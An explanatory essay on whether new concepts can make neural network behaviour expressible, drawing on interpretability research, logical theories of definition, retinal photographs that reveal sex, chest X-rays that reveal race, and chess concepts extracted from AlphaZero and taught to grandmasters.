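# Can new concepts make unexplained neural network behaviour expressible?

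## What it means for a network's behaviour to be expressible

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called weights, are not chosen by engineers. A training procedure adjusts them gradually until the program does well on many examples, so engineers know how a network was trained but not what it learned. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, and they often meet behaviour that they can observe and reproduce but cannot put into words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that vocabulary is part of the problem, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts.

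Whether new terms would help depends on what they are supposed to achieve, and having a word for a behaviour can achieve very different things. For example, in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six language models (networks that produce text) a hundred everyday requests with something slightly off about them, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. In nearly every reply, the model either wrote what the user wanted or asked for clarification instead. Jalal-Kamali called the second kind of response "derail".

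Naming a set of replies identifies which replies are under discussion, and a researcher could have introduced the name by pointing at a pile of transcripts and saying "these".

Describing takes more: an account good enough that a reader who never saw the pile can sort new replies correctly. Jalal-Kamali wrote definitions into a rubric and had all six models apply it to every reply without knowing which model had written it. How far the judges agree is then a rough test of the descriptions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.53 on the plain requests and 0.89 on versions that pressed harder for the unkind framing. Elsewhere in the study the descriptions did worse. The rubric had names for three ways of obeying an instruction to keep values out of the reasoning, and the judges could tell those three apart only at 0.41, against 0.81 for two ways of resisting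 the instruction. All five had names; the descriptions worked well for two. (The judges were models, so human readers might split the replies differently.)

Predicting and changing the behaviour are also separate from naming or describing it. In Llama, an open-weight model, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal numbers, taken before the reply began, predicted which way the reply would go with 0.87 accuracy. Adding one pattern to those numbers raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%. Removing the pattern cut the natural rate by more than half, and a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Someone with no idea what the pattern represents could still have found it and added or removed it. Even a person who had the name, the description and the pattern would not know why Llama learned this behaviour in training.

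### Layers, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments produced by a fixed splitting procedure. The splits can ignore meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which may be split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A text enters the network as a sequence of embeddings and passes through a stack of layers.

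In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two things to every list. One brings in information from other positions in the text, and the other reworks the list at its own position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running total, which in simplified form is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

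where h_0 is the embedding. The list h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ for that position. After the last layer the model compares the total with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary, and the comparison determines which token is likely to come next.

An activation in a large model has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has one clear meaning, since it may respond strongly to several subjects that look unrelated to people. Researchers therefore look for patterns across all the entries and call these patterns features. The simplest such pattern is a direction. For a toy activation with three entries, (2, −1, 4), and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. If that total is high on text about dogs and low on everything else, the direction is a candidate for a dog feature. Barez and colleagues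 also require that tampering with the direction change what the model does about dogs. They regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation. It holds for many features but has well-studied counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting parts of the space.

A puzzle that spread online in 2025 gives some idea of how directions combine. A chatbot asked for the seahorse emoji may insist that one exists, then struggle to produce it. There is no such emoji, and a formal proposal for one failed in 2018, according to a passage by Theia Vogel in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation, which is that the model builds an activation amounting to "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token in its vocabulary matches the sum. English has a phrase for this combination even though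 the model has no token for it. The harder cases are those where the model represents something that English has no phrase for.

Researchers can also use directions to change a model's behaviour. To steer a model, they average the activations from examples that show a behaviour, subtract the average from examples that do not, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. In the toy case, adding five times the direction turns (2, −1, 4) into (5, −1, 8), and the reading rises from 4.4 to 9.4. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes a harmless application, in which moving activations along a direction that separates English from Chinese is used to switch the model's language. A single output token is enough to show whether the switch worked. Each language's activations occupy a separate region, so the method adjusts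 the size of the change for each input to reach the target language's region.

Steering does not always work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that it is more reliable when the two sets of example activations separate more cleanly. Barez and colleagues note that even when steering works, it may move several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the model would not normally use, so a successful result supports a causal claim but does not explain the behaviour.

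### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights has, in one sense, a complete account of it, because they can compute its output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how odd this makes the field, since observations are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and researchers can intervene on any part of the system at any time. They compare these researchers to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Yet this access does not by itself produce understanding. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about a full trace of the computation, and add that researchers have mapped the entire wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but the map alone has not told them how the animal works.

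In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, the weights do not compress a network's behaviour in a way a person can use. Someone could record the position of an idealised pendulum at every instant in an endless table. An equation and a starting position can replace that table, and they also give the positions nobody recorded. A weights file is shorter than a table of every possible input and its output, but it doesn't give the reader a regularity she can apply to new inputs, so she has to run the arithmetic again each time. Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't make it easier to understand.

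This makes understanding partly a matter of convenience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader starts with and what she wants to do with the result. Someone who wants to nudge a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. But arithmetic is also a language people invented, and every behaviour of every network can already be expressed in it by writing out the weights. Claiming that a behaviour can or cannot be put into words therefore means very little unless we specify which language and how many words.

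### Extending a language by definition

The plainest way to add a word is to define it from words already in use. Let a "sorryfusal" be a refusal that opens with an apology:

x is a sorryfusal =df x is a refusal, and x opens with an apology.

Logicians traditionally require a definition that adds a new word to a language to be eliminable and conservative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) states both requirements exactly, using L for the old language and L⁺ for the language with the new word. A definition is eliminable if every sentence of L⁺ is provably equivalent, in L⁺, to some sentence of L. It is conservative if every sentence of L that is provable in L⁺ is also provable in L.

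The new word passes the eliminability test because a longer phrase can replace it without changing the meaning. "Sorryfusals became rarer after the update" means the same as "Refusals that open with an apology became rarer after the update". The word is also conservative, because any argument that uses it can use the longer phrase instead and reach the same conclusion about refusals and apologies.

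By contrast, a definition can also include a claim about the model, as in "A sorryfusal is a refusal that opens with an apology, and the model gives one only when it is unsure." A reader can derive from this that the model opens a refusal with an apology only when it is unsure, which doesn't use the new word and couldn't be proved before the definition was added. That claim needs evidence like any other, even though it appears in a definition. This mistake is easy to make when naming network behaviour, because a vivid name can easily suggest a theory. For example, "smuggled values", one of the names in Jalal-Kamali's rubric, suggests concealment.

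A proper definition can still enrich a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that L⁺ may contain a predicate, and so a concept, that has no single counterpart in L. But L⁺ cannot contain a sentence whose truth conditions no sentence of L could capture. So if some fact about a network were inexpressible in English, no word defined in English would make it expressible.

A new word can make an enormous practical difference even if it can be defined in existing words. If one term uses an old word twice in its definition, a second term uses the first twice, and the pattern continues, then the full definition of the twentieth term contains the old word 2²⁰ times, or just over a million. Every one of these terms could be eliminated in principle, but no one could follow a conversation that replaced them all with their full definitions. Hewitt and colleagues concede to their critics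 that any machine concept may well have a description in existing words, though a long and cumbersome one. They argue for coining words mostly because new words let people express such concepts briefly and combine them with other words. A behaviour may therefore be expressible in existing words in principle, but only through a description too long for people to remember or use.

### Extending a language by pointing

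The other way to add a word is to point at something and name it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone looks at a bush and says, "Let the insect on that branch be called Charlie." The language can now single out that insect, which it may not have been able to do before. The Encyclopedia notes that such terms can fail both tests. There may be no older phrase that can replace "Charlie", and naming the insect may convey new information, if only that there is an insect on the branch.

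Researchers can refer to something inside a network by giving a procedure for finding it. For example, they can take a model's average activation on requests it refuses, subtract its average on matched requests it complies with, and call the resulting direction *r*. This procedure fixes what *r* refers to without giving its meaning. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the same point about "Jack the Ripper". The description "the man who murdered these people" fixed whom the name referred to, but the name isn't synonymous with the description, because the same man might have murdered nobody. Similarly, the direction would have existed in the model even if the researchers had picked different requests and never found it.

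Whether a term is eliminable depends on the starting language. If that language includes layer numbers and coordinates for this particular network, *r* is eliminable, because its several thousand coordinates can replace it. But the everyday English of requests, topics and tones of voice may have no phrase that picks out the inputs on which *r* is highly active. Somebody who wants to know what the model is responding to needs a description in everyday English, because the coordinates identify the direction exactly without describing those inputs.

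Pointing to a structure can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several internal structures that contribute to it, in which case the name "the refusal direction" overstates its role. People also choose which word to attach to a structure. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a single unit that tracked the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well and became known as the "sentiment neuron". They would prefer to write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

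Pointing is not a second-best method, since much new vocabulary for networks has to begin with it. Researchers may point at a batch of odd replies, at one of the thousands of directions in a learned feature dictionary, or at a contrast between good and bad answers that they use to train a new token's embedding. The pattern called "derail" was first picked out through a close reading of replies and then given a written definition. An attempt to define *r* in the same way may or may not succeed.

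### Two overlapping sets of concepts

Hewitt and colleagues describe two overlapping sets, M for the concepts machines have and H for the concepts people have. Barez and colleagues define a concept in a way that favours neither side, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify as the same across different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. Dogs and the colour red presumably fall in the overlap, while some human concepts lie outside M. The concepts in M but outside H are the ones relevant to inexpressible behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues include among them whatever lay behind the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody has yet understood its general idea.

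This picture simplifies the facts in at least two ways. Membership in H is a matter of degree, since Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection. H also grows as people learn. A concept outside H today might be one that a long phrase could already convey, one that a person could learn from examples, or one that no person could ever acquire. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call only the last kind "alien concepts". They conjecture that few or none of these matter much to how networks behave, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this.

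How much the two sets overlap is an empirical question, and people disagree even about whether the overlap will grow or shrink as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the sets will merge as models grow, which its supporters base on models' progress from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code. They argue that a machine that surpasses people at something must be doing what people do not yet know how to do, so progress beyond human level should widen the gap. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system can also outperform people by searching further or remembering more with familiar concepts, and superior performance alone does not show whether new concepts are involved.

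The concepts that researchers have found so far are not a fair sample of the concepts networks use. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability work concentrates on concepts people readily understand. Such work will find many concepts that networks share with people, regardless of how many other concepts networks use.

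## Telling sex from retinal photographs: human measurements that partly explain a classifier

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye. The optic disc is the pale oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Blood vessels branch out from it, and the macula lies to one side. The centre of the macula, the fovea, gives the sharpest vision. Ophthalmologists have studied this view since the mid-1800s without learning to tell men's eyes from women's. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 26 ophthalmologists saw a man's and a woman's photograph side by side and had to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

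Neural networks do far better. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (preprint 2017, journal article 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on about 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients. They were mainly interested in risk factors for heart disease, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and included sex among them. On photographs of patients not used in training, the AUC for sex was 0.97 in both a British and an American group.

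The network gives each photograph a score for how male it is. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen man's photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ophthalmologists' test with pairs measured the same thing, so their result is comparable to an AUC of 0.516. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of single photographs that a network labels correctly. If the scores for men and women form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% accuracy.

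Other groups have since repeated the result with somewhat lower scores. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), clinicians built a network with a commercial tool that needs no programming. It reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of that drop came from eyes with disease around the fovea, where accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% for the other eyes. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O’Byrne and colleagues, 2024), lists a Swiss network that reached an AUC of only 0.80 from photographs but 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina.

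### From regions to properties

Poplin and colleagues tried to locate the signal with attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each prediction without knowing what the network was predicting. In the maps for sex, they found the optic disc highlighted 78% of the time and the vessels 71%. But the vessels were also highlighted in 95% of the maps for age, 91% for smoking and 98% for systolic blood pressure, so pointing to the vessels cannot fully explain how a network makes four different predictions. The maps don't show whether the width, angle, colour or number of the vessels matters. They also came from separate, smaller networks trained for the purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97.

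Later maps have the same limitation. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks on images from people with diabetic eye disease. Their maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men, but they acknowledge that the maps do not show which lesions or other features the networks use.

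Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) went further by testing candidate features one at a time in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter replying to a paper of the same title. They trained a network to classify sex with 82.9% accuracy, then moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula mattered in about half. They then marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs to see whether size, shape or the distance between them separated the sexes. Men and women largely overlapped on these measurements.

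Colleagues had offered other guesses, one of which concerned the X chromosome. In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches off one of them at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so they would lack this pattern. If the network depended on it, it should often have classified their eyes as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so Dieck and colleagues dropped the idea.

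After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, the researchers settled on the angles between the vessels leaving the optic disc. They built an online quiz that taught people to judge these angles, gave them 50 practice photographs with the answers, then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants scored 54% on average, which is better than chance but far below the network's 82.9%.

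### The fundus sex index

For *Factors in color fundus photographs that can be used by humans* (2020), the paper that prompted this letter, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues photographed the retinas of 112 healthy volunteers and measured properties that ophthalmologists already had words for. Some described colour, such as how green the retina is beside the disc. Others described shape, such as how oval the disc is and at what angle the main arteries leave it. A statistical model selected seven of these properties and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78.

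Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 measurements on one small group without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, if 40 measurements were unrelated to sex, two on average would still appear related by chance. The later work on Kumejima, an island in southern Japan, is less prone to this problem because it used 1,653 eyes and kept every measurement in the model. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) turned the model's output into a new term, the fundus sex index.

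The index combines 42 numbers. Six describe geometry: four vessel angles, the angle from the disc to the fovea, and the disc's shortest diameter divided by its longest. The other 36 describe colour at nine places, eight around the disc and one at the fovea. At each place the model uses the average red, green and blue (R, G and B) and the red share,

R / (R + G + B).

The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a value between 0 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). It finds the weights β by maximising

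(fit to the known sexes) − λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where the second part discourages large weights that would fit the accidents of one sample, and λ sets how strongly. The researchers tested the model on each eye after fitting it to all the others. The AUC was 0.804. Women's eyes tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener retina around the disc.

The term "fundus sex index" extends the language through a definition, so anyone with the weights can replace it with a long formula about colours and angles. Yet Yamashita and colleagues write that it is unclear what the index's values represent. To find out, they looked for other things that vary with it. Among men and women together, the index correlates with height at −0.40, but within each sex the correlation is close to zero, so the overall figure reflects only that men are taller. Within each sex,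 the index correlates weakly with the length of the eyeball, at about −0.12 for men and −0.13 for women, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) found that women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine eyes by this measure. But only 27 women in the sample had diabetes, and the associations disappeared when all the factors were analysed together. Age may be a better clue. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) followed schoolchildren from about age eight to eleven, and the measurements' success at telling the sexes apart rose from 56.3% to 73.1%. In the 2026 paper, they suggest sex hormones as a possible reason, but no study has compared the index with hormone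 levels.

### Hypotheses drawn from the network

Delavari and colleagues tried to get their concepts from a network instead of from clinical practice. They trained one on only 3,306 photographs, and it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They used software to alter photographs so that the network's male or female score went up. The male versions repeatedly gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs stood out more. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 claims they could check by measuring photographs, for example that the vessels in men's eyes have more branches.

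Nine of the 14 claims held up on 100 new photographs. Five of those nine held up again on another 400, this time with a correction for the number of tests. According to these five, men's eyes had a greater total vessel length, more branches, more points where branches meet or end, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

The surviving differences are small. The gap in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the first set to 0.27 in the second. Differences often shrink like this when researchers retest only the strongest results from a small sample. The largest gap in the second set was 0.30 standard deviations, which on its own would give an AUC of about 0.58.

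Even so, people could use the descriptions. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, the ophthalmologists' score on pairs rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and a group with no experience of fundus photographs improved just as much. The trained people came close to the network's AUC. The lesson included practice on 50 pairs with the answers shown, so some of the gain may have come from the examples rather than the descriptions. But Dieck and colleagues' participants also practised on 50 photographs with answers and barely improved, which suggests that practice alone does not explain the gain. Other researchers have taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from a game-playing network.

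### How much the measurements recover

One way to compare the 42 measurements with Poplin and colleagues' network is to ask how far each rises above guessing:

(0.804 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5) ≈ 0.65.

By this count, the measurements recover about 65% of the network's performance. The figure is 59% for the 2020 model with seven measurements. These percentages depend on the scale, because raising an AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 is much harder than raising it from 0.50 to 0.57. If the scores again form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means the average scores for men and women are 2.7 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.804 means they are 1.2 apart. On that scale, the measurements recover a little under half of the network's performance.

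The result also depends on the choice of network. The first method gives 71% when measured against the 0.93 of Korot and colleagues' network, and there is nothing to recover with the Swiss network. Much of the difference between networks seems to come from how many photographs they were trained on.

| Predictor | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network, Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
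| Network, Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Network, healthy eyes, Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Network, diabetic eyes, Delavari and colleagues | 2,071 | 0.72 and 0.75 |
| 42 measurements, Yamashita and colleagues | 1,653 | 0.80 |

With only a few thousand photographs, the measurements did better than the networks. This is not surprising, because the model that uses them has to learn only 42 weights, while Poplin and colleagues' network had 22 million. The networks gain much more from extra data, and the 42 measurements would probably not reach 0.97 even with a million more eyes. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in age, ethnicity and health, and nobody has tested the index outside Kumejima.

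Some of the signal that the measurements miss may lie at the macula. Korot and colleagues' network did worse when disease affected that area, and only four of the 42 measurements describe it, all of them colours. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner retinas there, even after adjusting for eye length. The index does not include thickness, though thickness may not be detectable in a flat photograph. Korot and colleagues suggest that part of the signal consists of brightness variations too subtle for people to see. Their network was still 77% accurate on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

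### Whether the network uses the same measurements

Even if a set of measurements matched the network's AUC exactly, the network might still be using something else. Two predictors can have the same AUC while making mistakes on different people. Sex also affects many parts of the eye, so there may be several different sets of features that predict it.

Comparing mistakes is therefore more informative than comparing scores. Dieck and colleagues did a version of this with their quiz and found no significant relationship between whether people classified a photograph correctly and how confident the network was about it. If the network had relied mainly on the angles that people learned to judge, the same photographs should have tended to be easy for both. However, people's judgements of angles are noisy, which would weaken any relationship.

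Altering the photographs gives stronger evidence. Dieck and colleagues had processed their photographs, which removed most of the colour differences between the sexes, and their network still reached 82.9%. So a network can do well without most of the colour information, though 36 of the 42 measurements describe colour. But the network's predictions on the original and processed photographs overlapped little, which they take as a sign that colour carries information about sex. Both could be true if networks use colour when it is available and other properties when it is not.

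Delavari and colleagues also intervened by using software to alter photographs, and adding vessel-like tubes raised the male score. This supports the claim that vessels matter to their network, but the software was free to change anything in the image. A direct test would change only one property of a photograph, such as the angle between two veins, and check the network's output. None of these studies did that. They found real differences between men's and women's eyes, but much weaker evidence that networks use those particular differences.

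### Race in chest X-rays

Networks can also identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, and the obvious explanations do not account for how well they do it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 for the networks, compared with 0.55 for body mass index alone and 0.61 for the pattern of diagnosed diseases. The networks could still identify race when the researchers kept only certain parts of the body, or only the coarse or the fine detail of the images. Since no single region was essential, an attention map is little help in explaining the result.

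Some later progress came from looking beyond anatomy. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) showed that the technical settings used to take and process the images affect what networks predict about race, partly because of biases in the original hospital data. These settings account for only part of the signal, but researchers could not have found that part by adding more anatomical measurements. The retinal studies have also listed mostly anatomical properties.

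### What a missing concept does to the others

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept frustration* that a missing concept can distort the relations among existing concepts, so the lack of a 43rd concept in the retinal vocabulary could also affect how the other 42 relate. They give the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. If she travels down towards the Earth's centre, she gets closer to both, which makes no sense to her until she has the concept of depth.

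They study models that must first estimate a set of human concepts and then compute the answer from those estimates alone. The fundus sex index has a similar structure, since everything it uses must pass through the 42 measurements. For two known concepts, 1 and 2, and a direction 3 from a feature dictionary, they define frustration as

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁₃ × S₂₃),

where Z₁₂ is the similarity between the known concepts and the S terms are their similarities to the direction. In the flat-Earth case, the two distances oppose each other, so Z₁₂ is negative. Both also oppose depth, and multiplying two negatives gives a positive, so the signs disagree. The similarities count only differences in activations that would change the model's answer. Ordinary geometric similarity, which counts all differences equally, did not reliably detect frustration in their experiments.

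For a simplified mathematical model, they also derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan √(K/U).

K is the useful signal in the known concepts, including any indirect information about the missing one. U is the signal that cannot be recovered from the known concepts, plus noise. When K and U are equal, accuracy is 75%. Frustration lowers K when the missing concept's indirect signal works against the known concepts' direct signal. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration reduced the accuracy of models limited to the known concepts, but unrestricted networks did equally well whether the missing concept opposed or reinforced the known ones.

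Parisini and colleagues then tried real data. In one task, a model had to detect sarcastic headlines using positive sentiment and negative sentiment, which normally oppose each other. The missing concept was emotional intensity, which rises with both. In the other, a model told gulls from terns using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the third concept changed how the model represented the first two and reduced the frustration between them. The statistical support is weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each case, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also took the missing concepts from existing human labels or an existing sentiment classifier, so they didn't have to discover them.

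## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that have no word yet, unlike those in the concept frustration experiments. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any person. The researchers extracted directions from its activations, turned each one into a set of puzzles and gave the puzzles to four of the world's best players.

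Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's activations. The difficulty was finding concepts that humans didn't already have, without knowing in advance what they would be.

### From search lines to a concept vector

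AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore lines, which are sequences of moves and replies, and selects the best move it finds. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the concepts behind plans, so they compared whole lines. They paired the line that the search rated highest from a given position with a lower-rated line that it had also explored. They ignored pairs with similar ratings, because the choice between such lines might be arbitrary.

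They then looked for a concept vector, a direction that gives a higher reading on the better line at every step. If z⁺_t is the activation after t moves of the better line and z⁻_t is the activation at the same point in the worse one, the vector v must satisfy

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t,

where v · z is the reading of activation z along v. Suppose the activations have three entries. After one move they are (2, −1, 4) on the better line and (2, 3, 1) on the worse one, and after two moves they are (1, 0, 5) and (3, −2, 2). A vector that reads only the third entry meets both conditions, since 4 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2.

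Many vectors usually qualify. The method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs, which pushes most of them to zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. Finding this vector is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer cannot get stuck on a solution that is only the best among its neighbours.

The researchers reversed the inequality for good plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also added worse lines that branch off from the best one at later moves. The vector then has to separate the plan from several alternatives, which makes it less likely to capture a chance feature of one comparison.

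### Filtering for teachability and novelty

A vector found this way may still represent a textbook idea, or fit only the position it came from. To improve their chances of finding an advanced concept, Schut and colleagues took positions from AlphaZero's games and used those where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% of the points against the other.

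The researchers then collected prototypes for each candidate vector, which are other positions where the same vector separates the best line from a worse one. They used these to teach a student network, an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the finished network, then counted how often the two networks chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

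The student trained on prototypes improved more than the comparison student on the concept's test positions, as the researchers had hoped, but it also did so on random positions. It must therefore have learned something broader than one concept from the prototypes, and a human pupil could too.

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a fixed number of these directions:

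novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

The researchers kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first stage, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages.

The filter compares the positions that arise in AlphaZero's games and in human games, so an idea can count as "novel" even if grandmasters understand it, provided it seldom arises in their games. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which biases the comparison in their favour. As separate evidence, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions that each collection of games spans. In one of the two late layers they used, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, about 5% higher for AlphaZero. This suggests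 that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but the count cannot show that the extra part consists of concepts.

### Human concepts in early and late layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested whether its activations reveal six textbook concepts, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a secure advanced square for a knight. One of their three tests adapted the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues. That test typically detected the concepts with 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but by the fifteenth of 18 layers its accuracy had dropped to between 50% (guessing) and 65%.

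Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly alien with depth. But one would also expect the decline in human concepts if the later layers discard information once the network has used it to evaluate a move, without replacing it with new concepts.

The concept-vector test also reads the activation at only one of the 79 positions in the network's input sequence, so the information could have moved to other positions. Another of their tests reads all 79, and its accuracy also declined with depth. But its best results on ordinary chess were only 57–67%, compared with 77–86% for the concept vectors. Its input included everything the concept vectors used, so its low scores must be partly due to weakness in the test itself.

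The researchers also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, which makes memorised openings useless. Concept vectors fitted to ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning the principles behind them. It could equally mean that the vectors do not transfer well.

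### What the grandmasters learned

The four players in Schut and colleagues' study were current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation in four positions per concept. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new positions from the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

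| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Nearly half of the gain came from the first player. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (how much an average would vary by chance) of 0.12. But given those counts, an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. As a cruder check, if rises and falls were equally likely, scores would rise on eight or more of the ten concepts that changed about 5% of the time. The players probably did improve, but the evidence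 is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

We can't tell from the scores whether the grandmasters improved because they learned particular concepts or because they got used to AlphaZero's style of play. The student network was compared with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Nor did anyone check whether players who had studied one concept improved on puzzles from another.

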